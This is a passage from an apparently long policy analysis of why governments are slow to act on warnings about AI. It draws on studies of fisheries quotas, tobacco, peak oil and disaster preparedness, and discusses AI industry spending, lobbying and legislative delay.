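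The results were similar for emails, so the cost of paper and postage can't explain the gap. The gap also appeared within individual cities, so it didn't arise simply because better-run cities already sent more letters. Some staff still remembered the trials years later, and in 14 of the 15 cases where they mentioned the results, they remembered them correctly.

DellaVigna and colleagues blame inertia. An existing letter already has a budget and a person whose job is to send it, so the city only has to change the wording. With a new letter, someone has to decide to send it again, and cities that dropped a new message generally sent nothing at all. City employees said their leaders could help most by making adoption a priority, and they ranked stronger evidence near the bottom. An important weakness of the study is that nobody chose at random which trials would use an existing letter, so part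 of the gap may reflect something unmeasured, such as how much each department cared about the subject.

A Brazilian experiment with 1,818 mayors at a 2016 convention in Brasília was more encouraging (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021, *How Research Affects Policy*). The researchers invited 881 of the mayors, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session on letters that remind people to pay their taxes, and 38% of those invited came. The presenter described several trials in which the letters had worked and handed out a short written summary. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who did not know which mayors had been invited phoned the town halls. About 32% of the uninvited municipalities used reminders, and attending the session raised the likelihood of using them by 10 percentage points.

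Hjort and colleagues calculated this estimate by comparing all the invited mayors with the uninvited ones and adjusting for those who stayed away. Before that adjustment, the invitation raised the use of reminders by only about four points. The adjusted estimate is also imprecise, with a standard error of 5.3 points and a 95% interval from just below zero to about 21 points.

The reminder letters were cheap, simple and politically harmless, and mayors could adopt them largely on their own authority. Hjort and colleagues chose them partly for those reasons and caution that officials might respond less to evidence about costlier or more contentious policies. Some mayors may have needed only to hear that such letters existed. Still, a single session changed what some governments did more than a year later, which is hard to reconcile with the view that politicians ignore research.

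Neither study involved anything as contentious as AI, but responses to larger warnings show a similar pattern. Britain created its AI Safety Institute by repurposing a taskforce that already had a budget. California's SB 53 built on safety frameworks that many companies had already promised at Seoul. When GAO asked for more work on peak oil, the Energy Information Administration added a session to its conference. The Sanders-Casar bill, by contrast, depends on a new department. Forecasters who want a quick response might do well to ask which existing test, form or budget an official could change.

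### The money committed to AI

AI companies are now building expensive, interconnected assets like those Unruh describes. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned capital spending of about $725 billion for 2026, 77% more than in 2025, according to *Financial Times* figures reported by Tom's Hardware. Most of this pays for data centres and the chips inside them.

Governments have come to rely on such spending for economic growth. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who advised Barack Obama, calculated in September 2025 that investment in information-processing equipment and software made up only 4% of American GDP but accounted for 92% of its growth in the first half of that year. This overstates the dependence, because American companies import much of the equipment and, as Furman pointed out, lower interest rates and cheaper electricity would have helped other industries to grow without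 the boom. But a treasury secretary considering a pause in AI development can see the growth that would stop more easily than the growth that might replace it.

Well-meant policies can deepen dependence on the AI industry. Crowell & Moring describe a proposal by Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, for a fund to retrain workers as AI changes their jobs, financed by revenue linked to the depreciation of AI data centres. If Congress adopted it, the retraining would depend on companies continuing to build data centres, and training providers would have a reason to defend the industry.

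In the first big vote in Congress after the midterms, senators largely took data centres for granted and considered who should pay for them rather than whether companies should build so many. On 9 November, six days after voters had restricted data centres in dozens of towns, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on energy and permitting. The bill would direct the federal energy regulator to protect other customers from the costs of supplying data centres.

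Seto, Davis and colleagues, in *Carbon Lock-In*, attribute the persistence of fossil fuels partly to the high cost and long life of the equipment. AI should be easier to redirect in this respect, because technology companies usually write off their servers after about six years, while a power station can run for forty. A government could phase in a limit on AI as the chips wore out and spare investors much of the loss. The buildings, power lines and gas turbines will last much longer, however, and their owners will want them kept in use.

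### Standards and committees

A new rule needs supporting standards and institutions, which take time to set up. The EU's AI Act sets duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those that sort job applicants or decide who gets credit. The duties were due to start in August 2026, but the technical standards companies would use to show compliance were late, and some governments had not yet chosen authorities to enforce the law. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the duties. According to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the postponement took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first duties would have applied, and moved the start dates to December 2027 and August 2028.

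The EU took more than three years to pass the AI Act but only about eight months to postpone part of it. Postponement was easier because it required no new standards or inspectors, and companies had lobbied for it. The delay is fairly weak evidence about warnings of AGI, since the postponed duties mostly concern everyday uses of AI. The EU's rules for general-purpose models had already begun to apply in August 2025.

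In the United States, politicians are still arguing about who should write the rules. AI affects commerce, energy, employment and national security, and Congress already has a committee responsible for each of these subjects. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker of the House in January 2027, declined in October to rule out a select panel on AI. In November, some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against the idea to protect their jurisdictions, according to a Semafor report cited by Lau and colleagues. Senator Chris Van Hollen had backed a joint committee of both houses, but on 1 December he lost the Senate Democratic leadership election to Chuck Schumer, who had not said where he stood.

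Even a committee leader who is worried about AI would lose hearings, staff and influence by giving up control of the subject. Congress had a dispute over this kind of control in 2007, when Nancy Pelosi created a select committee on global warming. John Dingell, whose own committee handled energy, objected, and the House gave the new body no power to write legislation. Dingell's colleagues later replaced him as chairman, and in 2009 the committee approved a climate bill. The House passed it, but the Senate never voted on it.

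That episode suggests guarding jurisdiction does not always stop a bill. Existing committees have experienced staff and can start work immediately, while a new panel would have to hire first. The 2026 dispute shows that some leaders have a motive to keep the old arrangement, but it is too early to say that their resistance has delayed anything.

### What two years of legislating costs

Delay matters more when the subject changes quickly. A quantity that doubles every *d* months grows by a factor of 2<sup>*T*/*d*</sup> during a delay of *T* months. For AI, the most convenient quantity is the time horizon of the best models. Two years is a reasonable guess for the length of the legislative process, since nearly 20 months passed between the introduction of SB 1047 in California and the signing of SB 53.

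METR put the doubling time at about seven months for 2019 to 2025. In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute estimated it at a little over four months at an 80% success rate, and some recent estimates are closer to three months. The table starts from the Mythos preview's horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes, also at 80% success.

| Doubling time | Doublings in two years | Growth in time horizon | Length of task after two years |
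|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.4 | 11-fold | About four working days |
| 4 months | 6 | 64-fold | About five working weeks |
| 3 months | 8 | 256-fold | About 20 working weeks |

A legislator might start drafting a bill when the best model can reliably do a morning's work, and vote on it when a model can do somewhere between four days' and several months' work.

The spread between the rows is the main reason for caution. A doubling time of 4.2 months instead of 4 lowers the growth from 64-fold to 52-fold, and nobody can measure the rate that precisely. METR says its current tasks are unreliable for measuring horizons above 16 hours at 50% success, a level the Mythos preview had already reached. The tasks are also mostly software problems with clear answers, which are better defined than most jobs. A model that handles tasks 64 times as long is not 64 times as dangerous or useful. The trend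 may also slow within the two years.

Errors in the starting level matter much less. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which cut some recent values by up to 20%. With a four-month doubling time, a 20% cut amounts to five or six weeks of progress.

The damage from delay also depends on how legislators write the law. A rule based on a fixed number can go out of date before it takes effect, and Leicht believes that the growing imprecision of computing-power thresholds contributed to the veto of SB 1047. SB 53 still uses such a threshold to decide which developers it covers. But its main requirement, that developers publish and follow a safety framework, does not depend on what models can do in a given year, and a state department must recommend updates annually.

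### Whether positions on AI are still easy to change

In his May 2025 essay, Leicht argued that AI policy is easier to change than policy in older fields. Politicians knew little about AI and their parties had said little about it, so few of them had commitments to defend. He thought a major event could still overturn positions on AI, whereas in most fields it would shift them only slightly. If he is right, the history of cars and power stations is a poor guide to how AI policy will respond.

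Some later events support him. By mid-November 2026 the FRONTIER Act had 11 co-sponsors from both parties. Two Democrats and a Republican lead the new House caucus on AI safety, which has more than two dozen members. Abdul El-Sayed, newly elected to the Senate from Michigan, wants to ban superintelligence and AI systems that design more capable successors. None of these people is breaking with a settled party position, because neither party has one.

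But Leicht also wrote that economic and geopolitical incentives were already so strong that campaigners could make progress only during short openings. Those incentives have grown. The four largest spenders planned to invest over $300 billion more in 2026 than in 2025, when Leicht was writing. A senator can quickly change their mind about AI, but leaving a data centre idle would still be just as expensive.

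If Leicht is right about politicians and Unruh is right about capital, governments should find it fairly easy to adopt rules that let data centres keep running, and hard to adopt rules that would shut them down. So far they have behaved that way. California and New York passed laws on transparency and incident reporting, while no government has imposed a general pause on training advanced models. A simpler explanation, though, is that a pause demands much more than a reporting requirement does and would be harder to pass in any industry.

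If pauses fail only because they are demanding, they should be no harder to pass in 2028 than in 2026, but if lock-in also contributes, each year of construction should make them harder to pass unless something interrupts the process. Unruh (2002) later argued that industrial countries might need outside pressure to escape their dependence on fossil fuels. Local politics offers a small hint of lock-in. The industry won only one November ballot measure, in Harwood, North Dakota, where a data centre was already under way.

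## Competing interests and the credibility of those who warn

People who own data centres, oil wells or fishing boats are slow to change, and they can also organise, hire lobbyists and dispute warnings. Officials know this, so they often judge a warning partly by who would gain if they believed it.

### Why a few losers can beat many winners

Mancur Olson, an American economist, explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why small groups tend to defeat large ones when each member of the small group has much more at stake. Suppose a safety rule would cost five companies $1 billion each and be worth $100 to each of 130 million households. The households would gain $13 billion and the companies would lose $5 billion, so the rule is worth having. But each company could sensibly spend hundreds of millions of dollars to stop it, while a household that gave up a few weekends to campaign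 would lose more than it gained. Each household would also get its $100 if others did the campaigning, so if they all reason this way, nobody campaigns.

The imbalance is worse when the warning is about a future harm. If the $100 is a one-in-ten chance of avoiding a $1,000 loss, most households will never notice they gained anything, while the companies start paying in the year the rule takes effect.

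The political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted policies by whether their costs and benefits fall on a few people or many. He thought a policy with concentrated costs and widely spread benefits usually needs an entrepreneur, someone who takes up the cause and rouses the public, often after a scandal. Ralph Nader did this for car safety in the 1960s.

Wilson's scheme helps to explain why American voters restricted data centres while Congress left the training of AI models alone. The noise of a data centre affects one town, while the benefits of the AI inside it are spread around the world, so residents were the concentrated group in local votes. When the proposal is a limit on training, the companies are the concentrated group. Olson's argument describes only a tendency, however, since countries have passed clean air laws, which it would rule out if it always held.

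### European fish quotas

It is usually hard to say how far a government departed from expert advice. Fisheries are an exception because both the advice and the decision are numbers. The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), a scientific body, advises on the largest sustainable catch for each stock. European Union ministers then set binding limits at a closed three-day meeting.

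Carpenter, Kleinjans and colleagues (2016), in *Landing the blame*, compared about 1,500 of these catch limits with ICES advice for 2001 to 2015. Ministers exceeded the advice in about seven cases out of ten. The average excess was 20%, or about 471,000 tonnes a year, counting limits at or below the advice as zero excess.

The costs of a cut in fishing fall on a small group. About 145,000 people worked in EU sea fishing, out of a population of some 500 million. A skipper loses income this year, and the benefit goes later to whoever is still fishing. John Gummer, a former British fisheries minister, admitted that ministers argued about conservation only when they were discussing another country's fish.

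Spain and Portugal, which ICES advised to make the largest cuts, received limits 37% above the advice, while Finland's were 10% above. Across countries, the size of the advised change accounted for 56% of the variation in how far limits exceeded the advice. This fits the theory that ministers protect those with the most to lose, but part of the pattern is arithmetic, because the deepest recommended cuts would produce the largest excesses even if ministers simply repeated last year's limits.

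Ministers did move towards the advice. They still exceeded it about as often as before, but by less. The excess fell from 33% in 2001 to 7% in 2015. The New Economics Foundation's *Landing the Blame* (2017) extends the series to 2016 and, on a somewhat different measure, shows a fall from 42% to 12%. The foundation's last *Landing the Blame* briefing was Carpenter (2020), and more recent figures come from bodies that count differently.

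The European Commission (2025) reported that 81% of the 2026 fishing limits for stocks the EU manages alone in the Atlantic and the Skagerrak-Kattegat followed advice on sustainable yield. The campaign group ClientEarth reported in *Unsustainable EU and UK fishing limits fail to bring struggling fish stocks* (2025) that stocks shared with other countries did worse, naming North Sea cod, Celtic Sea haddock and mackerel, though it had not yet reviewed the agreements in detail. ClientEarth's *Environmental organisations urge the Commission to oppose rollover of Mediterranean fishing limits* (2026) adds that ministers repeated the previous year's limits in the western Mediterranean rather than adopt a proposal based on scientific advice.

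Fish stocks have still partly recovered. According to the Council of the EU, fleets overfished 67.5% of stocks in the north-east Atlantic and neighbouring seas in 2003, and 31% in 2024. The NFFO, a British fishermen's federation, had cited improving stocks in the industry's defence. In *Scientific advice and ministers' responsibility to manage fisheries*, it asks how the fisheries could be doing so well if ministers routinely gave in to a powerful lobby.

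Carpenter and colleagues measured how far ministers departed from the advice, but not how much lobbying contributed. Ministers may have worried about coastal jobs without being lobbied. But the case suggests that concentrated interests can delay a response for many years without defeating it. The scientists had two advantages that AI forecasters lack: ministers had to respond to their advice by setting catch limits every year, and a 2013 law set a 2020 deadline for fishing at sustainable levels.

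### Creating doubt

The fishing industry mostly argued about how much economic loss it could bear. An industry can also argue that the danger is unproven, which may be cheaper. *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), by the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, uses the internal papers of American tobacco companies to describe how this works. By the early 1950s, scientists had good evidence that smoking caused lung cancer. The companies could cast doubt on this evidence without refuting it. They paid for research into other causes of disease, publicised every uncertainty, and told journalists that fairness required them to report both sides. An executive at one company wrote in 1969 that "doubt is our product."

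Some of the same people later disputed other dangers. Frederick Seitz, a physicist and former president of the National Academy of Sciences, had helped R.J. Reynolds distribute $45 million for medical research. In 1984 he co-founded the George C. Marshall Institute, which challenged the evidence for global warming. Seitz and his colleagues were committed opponents of communism who saw environmental regulation as a step towards it, and Oreskes and Conway think this mattered more than money. Someone who knew only who paid Seitz and his colleagues would miss this political motive.

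The tobacco papers are unusually strong evidence because they show what the companies intended and what they did. But we can't tell from them how much sooner governments would have acted without the campaign, because millions of smokers also had reasons to prefer doubt.

### Motive and influence in the oil debate

The evidence about oil is weaker. Chapman (2013), in *The end of Peak Oil?*, argues that critics of peak oil had the support of commercial interests and relied on unreliable reserve figures and optimistic assumptions about substitutes. He shows that they had a motive, but he doesn't measure its effect. He also grants that those who predicted an early peak had motives too, since many were already critics of the oil industry.

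Chapman's own lists of forecasts fit the theory badly, because oil companies had an interest in reassuring investors but did not all do so. The head of Total, a French oil company, is among those expecting an early peak. Shell appears on both lists. Its 2008 scenarios had supply struggling to keep up by 2015, while one of its 2013 scenarios showed no visible peak.

Chapman makes a better case about the reserve figures. The OPEC cartel tied its members' production quotas to their reserves, so a country that declared more oil could sell more. Between 1982 and 1989, the Middle East's declared reserves rose 71%, from 388 to 663 billion barrels, and he attributes only a small part of the Saudi rise to discoveries and better methods. This suggests that producers' interests distorted the data every forecaster relied on, including forecasters with no stake in the result.

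Documents confirm that something similar happened at Shell. Kranakis (2014) recounts in *Peak Oil Theory in Canada's Globe and Mail* that the company cut its declared reserves five times in little over a year, by 5.8 billion barrels in all. In an internal email that came to light, a senior executive said he was "sick and tired of lying" about them.

Kranakis, a historian at the University of Ottawa, mainly studied how Canada's leading business newspaper covered peak oil from 2000 to 2014. She compared its peak oil articles with about 50 it ran on weather and climate science. Journalists explained how climate models worked and treated the scientists as authorities. None of them described peak oil theory in more than a sentence or two, and various writers called its supporters cranks, fanatics and a lunatic fringe. The journalists usually set these supporters against experts with ties to the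 oil industry, often without mentioning the ties. About 30 front-page articles on oil and petrol prices never mentioned depletion.

She attributes much of this to the interests of oil companies and governments. ExxonMobil said in newspaper advertisements that production showed "no sign of a peak". It also gave more than $600,000 over ten years to the Manhattan Institute, a think tank. Two of the institute's fellows wrote a book claiming that energy supplies were infinite, and the *Globe and Mail* quoted one of them in its main series on oil without mentioning that ExxonMobil had funded the institute.

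Kranakis shows that the coverage was lopsided, but her explanation for it is an inference. Her comparison with climate science counts against simply blaming industry money, because the newspaper respected climate scientists even though ExxonMobil had spent millions on groups that disputed global warming. She attributes the difference to the backing of a United Nations panel, which gave climate science an authority that peak oil theory lacked. If so, official backing mattered more than industry money. She also accuses some sceptical columnists of being loose with the facts, although they were right that total oil production would keep growing.

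The most serious allegation concerned the IEA, whose forecasts the British government used to argue that oil supplies were safe. On 9 November 2009 the *Guardian* published claims by two unnamed officials, one of whom had left the agency. Our World's *Oil Reserve Estimates Inflated?* reprints the article. The serving official said that the United States had encouraged the agency to understate how fast existing fields were declining and to overstate the chances of finding new ones. The agency was forecasting 105 million barrels a day by 2030. He said many colleagues thought even 90 to 95 million would be impossible to maintain but feared that a lower figure would cause panic in the markets.

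The agency denied the allegations. *IEA refutes criticism* (Badalova, 2009) quotes an email calling them groundless and the agency's analysis "independent and neutral". Richard Jones, the agency's deputy head, told CNN that the oil industry generally considered the agency too pessimistic (Whiteman, 2009, *Energy agency rejects whistleblower allegations of oil cover up*). The agency also said that hundreds of outside experts had reviewed its projections, as reported by a Falls Church News-Press columnist who sided with the whistleblowers.

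Two weeks later Fatih Birol, the agency's chief economist, spoke in New York. According to the Council on Foreign Relations transcript, *World Energy Outlook 2009* (2009), he said the world needed four new Saudi Arabias by 2030 just to keep production level, and joked that he would make it four and a half if that made his critics happy. He had said much the same a year earlier. These statements are hard to reconcile with the allegation that the agency was hiding the decline of old fields.

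The IEA case is the only allegation here of direct political influence over a forecast, and it rests on two anonymous sources. World supply passed 105 million barrels a day in 2025, five years earlier than forecast, so the whistleblower was wrong about what was possible. That doesn't rule out political pressure, since a forecast can turn out right for reasons the forecasters never considered, in this case largely shale.

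### Money in American AI politics

AI companies have entered politics quickly. In their filings for 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each reported spending about $3 million lobbying the federal government. Meta reported about $26 million, though it lobbies on many subjects besides AI.

Campaign spending is larger. Leading the Future, a group of political committees that wants light federal rules to replace state laws, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. Its main backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. *The New York Times* reported in February 2026 that Meta was putting $65 million into state races. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million that month to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. These sums date from before most of the campaign, so each side eventually spent more.

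Groups without a company behind them have much less money. AP reports that one, Irreplaceable, began a campaign in December 2026 to halt all frontier AI development, modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. Its budget is in the seven figures.

Leading the Future copied its approach from Fairshake, a committee funded by cryptocurrency companies. Fairshake spent about $40 million in 2024 against Sherrod Brown, then a senator from Ohio, and he lost. He might have lost anyway, since Trump won the state by 11 points. But other politicians noticed, and a committee only has to defeat a few people if the rest are afraid of being next. In 2026 Brown campaigned against data centres and won.

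Brown's return, the Democratic majorities and the lopsided votes on data centres show that the industry could not buy the result it wanted. Its money may still have had some effect, since nobody knows how the same candidates would have done without it. Committees also like to back likely winners, so a simple count of their victories is misleading. In 2018 the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman pooled 49 field experiments and estimated that campaign contact had, on average, no effect on whom Americans chose in general elections. Contact could change votes in primaries, where voters know less about the candidates and can't rely on party labels.

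Money may matter more between elections. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, an advocacy group asked 191 congressional offices to meet with some of its members, all of whom were donors. The group told some offices that the attendees were donors and others that they were local constituents. Senior staff and members of Congress made themselves available three to four times as often when the attendees were described as donors. The experiment measured access rather than votes, but an expert has to get a meeting before a forecast presented there can influence a vote.

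### The argument from competition with China

Opponents of limits on AI often argue that if the United States slows down, China will overtake it. Vance gave this as a reason for doubting that the United States could pause. An invented example shows when the argument holds. Suppose two countries each choose to race or slow down. A country gains 10 points if it wins the race, loses 10 if the other wins, and gets 0 for a draw. If either country races, there is a 20% chance of a catastrophe in which both lose *C* points. If both slow down, the chance is 5%. The table gives the first country's average result.

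| | The other slows down | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| It slows down | −0.05*C* | −10 − 0.2*C* |
| It races | 10 − 0.2*C* | −0.2*C* |

If the other country races, racing is always 10 points better, so Vance was right about that case. If the other country slows down, the better choice depends on how bad a catastrophe would be (*C*). When *C* is 50, racing is worth 0 and slowing down is worth −2.5, so each country races whatever the other does. When *C* is 100, racing is worth −10 and slowing down is worth −5, so each prefers to slow down if the other does. This preference begins when *C* passes about 67. The people who fear AI most therefore have the strongest case for an agreement with China, but not for stopping alone.

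Evidence from European fisheries suggests that this problem is real and not just an excuse. Where non-EU countries held a large share of a stock, ministers set catch limits 24% above the advice on average, according to Carpenter and colleagues, although data on these agreements are sparse. From 2010 to 2014 the countries that fish for mackerel could not agree on how to share it, and each set its own limit.

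There are several replies to the China argument. Many proposed rules, such as reporting incidents or hiring auditors, would delay a company far less than a pause would. China regulates AI too, and since August 2023 companies offering chatbots to the Chinese public have had to pass security reviews. The United States could also use part of any lead it has to test its systems more carefully. And if nobody can control a superintelligent system, it makes little difference which country builds it first. The hardest objection for supporters of an agreement to answer is that compliance would be difficult to verify, since satellites can spot a large data centre but not what its chips are computing.

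Companies tend to draw whichever conclusion about China suits their business. Jensen Huang, whose company, Nvidia, sells chips, has called American export controls a failure. Amodei, whose company buys chips and competes with Chinese developers, wants tighter controls. Either may be right, but officials should notice that neither argued for a policy that would cost his own company sales. Trump's reasons are also mixed, since AP reports that he values the industry both for global competition and for driving the stock market.

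### Companies that warn about their own products

Several AI companies say their product might be catastrophic, whereas tobacco companies denied that theirs was dangerous. Amodei said in 2025 that there was a one in four chance that AI's future would go "really, really badly", and Elon Musk told Fox News in 2023 that AI could destroy civilisation. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, compares the companies' plans to Russian roulette.

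Sceptics offer two explanations for why AI companies warn about their own technology. One is publicity, since saying that a product could end the world implies that it is powerful, which appeals to investors. A short timeline also helps a company that needs to raise billions of dollars before it makes a profit. The other explanation is that large companies want rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, made this accusation in 2023. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering".

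Economists have long known that regulation can protect the companies it regulates. Bruce Yandle's example was the American law against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported it on moral grounds and bootleggers because it closed their competitors for a day, but the bootleggers' motives did not make the Baptists wrong about alcohol.

OpenAI's record gives the sceptics some support. In May 2023, when regulation was unlikely to pass, its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the Senate for an agency to license the most powerful models. The company later opposed California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, and in May 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has also helped to fund the campaign against state AI laws.

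The companies' defenders point to rules and pauses that burdened the companies. One test is whether a company that did not believe its own warning would have done the same. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, but it already published a safety framework, so the law added little to its obligations and may have burdened its rivals more. Its cautious support for the final version of SB 1047 is stronger evidence of sincerity, because that bill would have exposed it to lawsuits. Axios reported that OpenAI suspended some of its training for two weeks in the summer of 2026, and Reuters reported in September that the company had shelved the release of a new model after safety tests. A company interested only in publicity would be unlikely to withhold its newest product. But both decisions followed the attack on Hugging Face, so fear of lawsuits may have contributed.

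Competition also limits how much a sincere company will give up. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. The same reasoning is used to argue against slowing down while China continues.

Some warnings are hard to explain as publicity for AI companies. Altman wrote in February 2015, ten months before he helped to found OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Publicity also can't explain the warnings from Russell and Bengio, who don't sell chatbots. People outside the companies have interests too, as many safety researchers depend on donors who already take the danger seriously. But the donors' interests differ in part from the companies', and it would be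 strange for such different motives to produce the same false belief.

To an official, a chief executive's sincerity matters less than whether anyone can check the claim. Outsiders can test a released model, but they mostly have to take a company's word for how much of its research is now done by AI. AP quotes Nat Purser, whose institute supports compulsory audits, as saying that models are becoming harder to oversee as they grow more powerful.

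### How listeners treat an interested source

People can discount even good evidence when its source has something to gain. In a 2012 study, Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues sent summaries of invented drug trials to 503 American doctors, of whom 269 replied. Some summaries named a drug company as the funder, some named the National Institutes of Health, and some named nobody. The odds that a doctor would be willing to prescribe the drug were about half as high with company funding as with government funding. The doctors marked down well-designed company-funded trials about as much as poorly designed ones.

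An interested source can also gain credibility by arguing against its interest. In 1966 Elaine Walster and colleagues showed students an interview with a convicted criminal. He persuaded few of them when he argued for weaker courts but was very effective when he argued for stronger ones. Politicians seem to benefit in the same way. Salil Benegal and Lyle Scruggs found in 2018 that corrections of false claims about climate change worked best when they came from Republicans.

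None of these experiments concerned AI, and they don't predict a single reaction to a company that warns about its own models. The reaction depends on what the listener already believes about the company's motives. The same sentence from Amodei can strengthen the belief of a senator who thinks the company would make more money by keeping quiet, and weaken the belief of one who thinks fear attracts investors and so takes the warning as advertising.

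Geoffrey Hinton avoided a competing interest by resigning from Google in May 2023. He said he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without having to consider how his words affected the company.

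## Voters, attention and the moment at which a warning arrives

An elected official may trust an expert who has nothing to gain and still have little reason to act, because prevention rarely wins votes. Take a mayor with a four-year term in a town with a 2% chance of a serious flood each year. If she raises taxes to build a flood wall, there is a 92% chance that no such flood comes before the next election, and voters will have seen only the taxes. If one does come and the wall holds, few people will realise what it saved them from. If she builds nothing, the odds of a flood are the same, and she can at least hand out relief money if one comes.

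### What voters reward

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested whether American voters behave this way. They combined county results from the presidential elections of 1988 to 2004 with records of disaster damage and federal spending. Between 1985 and 2004 the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief after disasters, such as compensation for lost crops, and $195 million a year on preparedness, such as flood control and earthquake planning.

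Healy and Malhotra compared each county's vote with its own vote in other elections, allowing for national swings, disaster damage and the previous result there for the president's party. Where relief rose from $1 to $10 a person over the three years before an election, that party gained about 0.8 percentage points. On average, it gained one extra vote for every $27,000 of relief. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote.

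Yet preparedness spending reduced damage. A 1% increase over two election cycles cut damage in the next cycle by about 0.105%. Preparedness spending averaged $670 million over two cycles and damage averaged $47 billion a cycle, so an extra $6.7 million prevented about $49 million of damage, or roughly $7 for every dollar. Flood defences also keep working in later cycles. After allowing for wear and for the interest the money could have earned elsewhere, Healy and Malhotra put the total value of a dollar of preparedness at about $15.

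The standard error of the damage estimate implies a range of about $3 to $27 for that figure. The figure is also an average over past projects, and the next project might be worth less if officials had already built the most urgent ones. Counties also did not receive the money at random. But even $3 would be a good return, and voters gave presidents no credit for it.

The word "myopic" in the study's title is slightly misleading. Relief in the year before an election won about as many votes as relief spread over three years, so voters did not simply forget. They also ignored preparedness projects that began and ended within one president's term, so successors getting the credit was not the only reason. Healy and Malhotra found that voters rewarded relief paid directly to individuals, but not relief spent on public purposes such as clearing debris.

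Voters may prefer cheques to public goods, whether the money comes before or after a disaster, or they may undervalue prevention. The data can't separate these explanations, because only 0.4% of preparedness spending went to individuals. A rule requiring companies to test AI models would do badly with voters under either explanation, because it would be preventive and send nobody a cheque.

Some prevention does seem popular. Governments spent heavily on airport security after the September 2001 attacks, and Healy and Malhotra point out that passengers see it every time they fly. In the late 1990s a federal programme called Project Impact gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million and involved local businesses and leaders in the planning. Between 1996 and 2000 the Democratic vote held up 1.9% better in those counties than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra treat this as only suggestive,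 since the counties may have differed in other ways. The Bush administration cancelled the programme in February 2001, on the day an earthquake hit the Seattle area, where Project Impact had reportedly helped to limit the damage.

### Policy windows and focusing events

Governments do sometimes pay for prevention, and political scientists have tried to explain when. The best-known account is by John Kingdon of the University of Michigan, who conducted 247 interviews in Washington in the late 1970s with people who worked on health and transport policy. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he described three largely independent processes. Officials notice problems, often because of a crisis or a change in a statistic. Specialists develop proposals, which can take years. Elections and shifts in public mood change what is politically possible.

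A policy window is a short period in which, all at once, officials accept that there is a problem, somebody has a workable proposal, and politicians are willing to adopt it. Kingdon thought it usually took a persistent advocate, whom he called a policy entrepreneur, to bring the three together.

The proposal often exists before the problem it ends up solving. Kingdon described how supporters of public transport first offered it as a solution to traffic jams, then to air pollution, and then to the fuel shortages of the 1970s. They wanted much the same buses and trains throughout. Forecasters tend to assume that they will establish the danger and officials will then look for a remedy. By the time officials start looking, the window for adopting one may have closed. Kingdon found that windows close when officials feel they have dealt with the problem, when an attempt fails, when the people involved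 change jobs, or when the event that opened the window drops out of the news. Some windows reopen on a schedule, as when a budget falls due, a law expires or European ministers meet to set the year's fishing limits.

Thomas Birkland, another American political scientist, studied the crises that open windows. In *After Disaster* (1997) he defined a focusing event as a sudden, fairly rare event that causes harm or reveals the possibility of worse harm, and that the public and officials learn about at practically the same time. The timing matters because it leaves officials and companies no time to play down the news. In March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled about 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska. Congress had argued for more than a decade about who should pay for oil spills, and in August 1990 it passed a law that settled the matter.

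Birkland found that hurricanes had less effect than oil spills on what Congress discussed, even though hurricanes did far more damage. He attributed this largely to hurricanes having no group of advocates at the time comparable to the one for earthquakes. Seismologists and engineers had spent years pressing for earthquake research and safer buildings, so each earthquake gave them another chance to be heard.

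The spending data are consistent with this. Healy and Malhotra found that as damage in a county rose, relief spending there also rose, but preparedness spending did not change significantly. Most disasters therefore create no opportunity for prevention. Hurricane Katrina, in August 2005, was an exception, and it created one in California, which it did not hit. In January 2005, experts had called the flood risk in the state's Central Valley a "ticking time bomb". In November 2006, Californians approved $4.1 billion for flood control after a campaign that cited Katrina in its ballot argument. The measure won 67% of the vote in Los Angeles County, although most of the money was for other places.

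Peak oil drew attention when oil prices reached a record in July 2008, but prices fell by more than two thirds before the end of the year. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 fits Birkland's definition of a focusing event, and proposals such as the FRONTIER Act were already in Congress. Of Kingdon's three conditions, the political one was missing because the president opposed most regulation.

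### How quickly attention fades

After Hurricane Betsy flooded New Orleans in 1965, the federal government began a large project to improve the city's levees, due to finish in 1978. The date slipped to 1991 and then to 2008, so the work was unfinished when Katrina hit. In late 2006, 30% of residents named repairing the levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% named hurricane protection as their top concern. Healy and Malhotra take this as evidence that even Katrina raised concern only temporarily. The drop is probably smaller than it looks, because the 2006 figure counts two answers per person and the 2008 figure counts one. Some residents may also have worried less because engineers were repairing the levees by then.

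Pandemic spending shows the same cycle over a longer period. A World Bank working group called it "panic and neglect" in 2017. After the anthrax letters of 2001, Congress gave state and local health departments about $940 million for emergencies in 2002, through a grant run by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. By 2019 the grant had fallen to about $675 million, roughly half its original value after inflation. Some of the decline was reasonable, since departments don't need to buy the same equipment every year. But during those years Congress repeatedly provided large sums once an outbreak was in the news.

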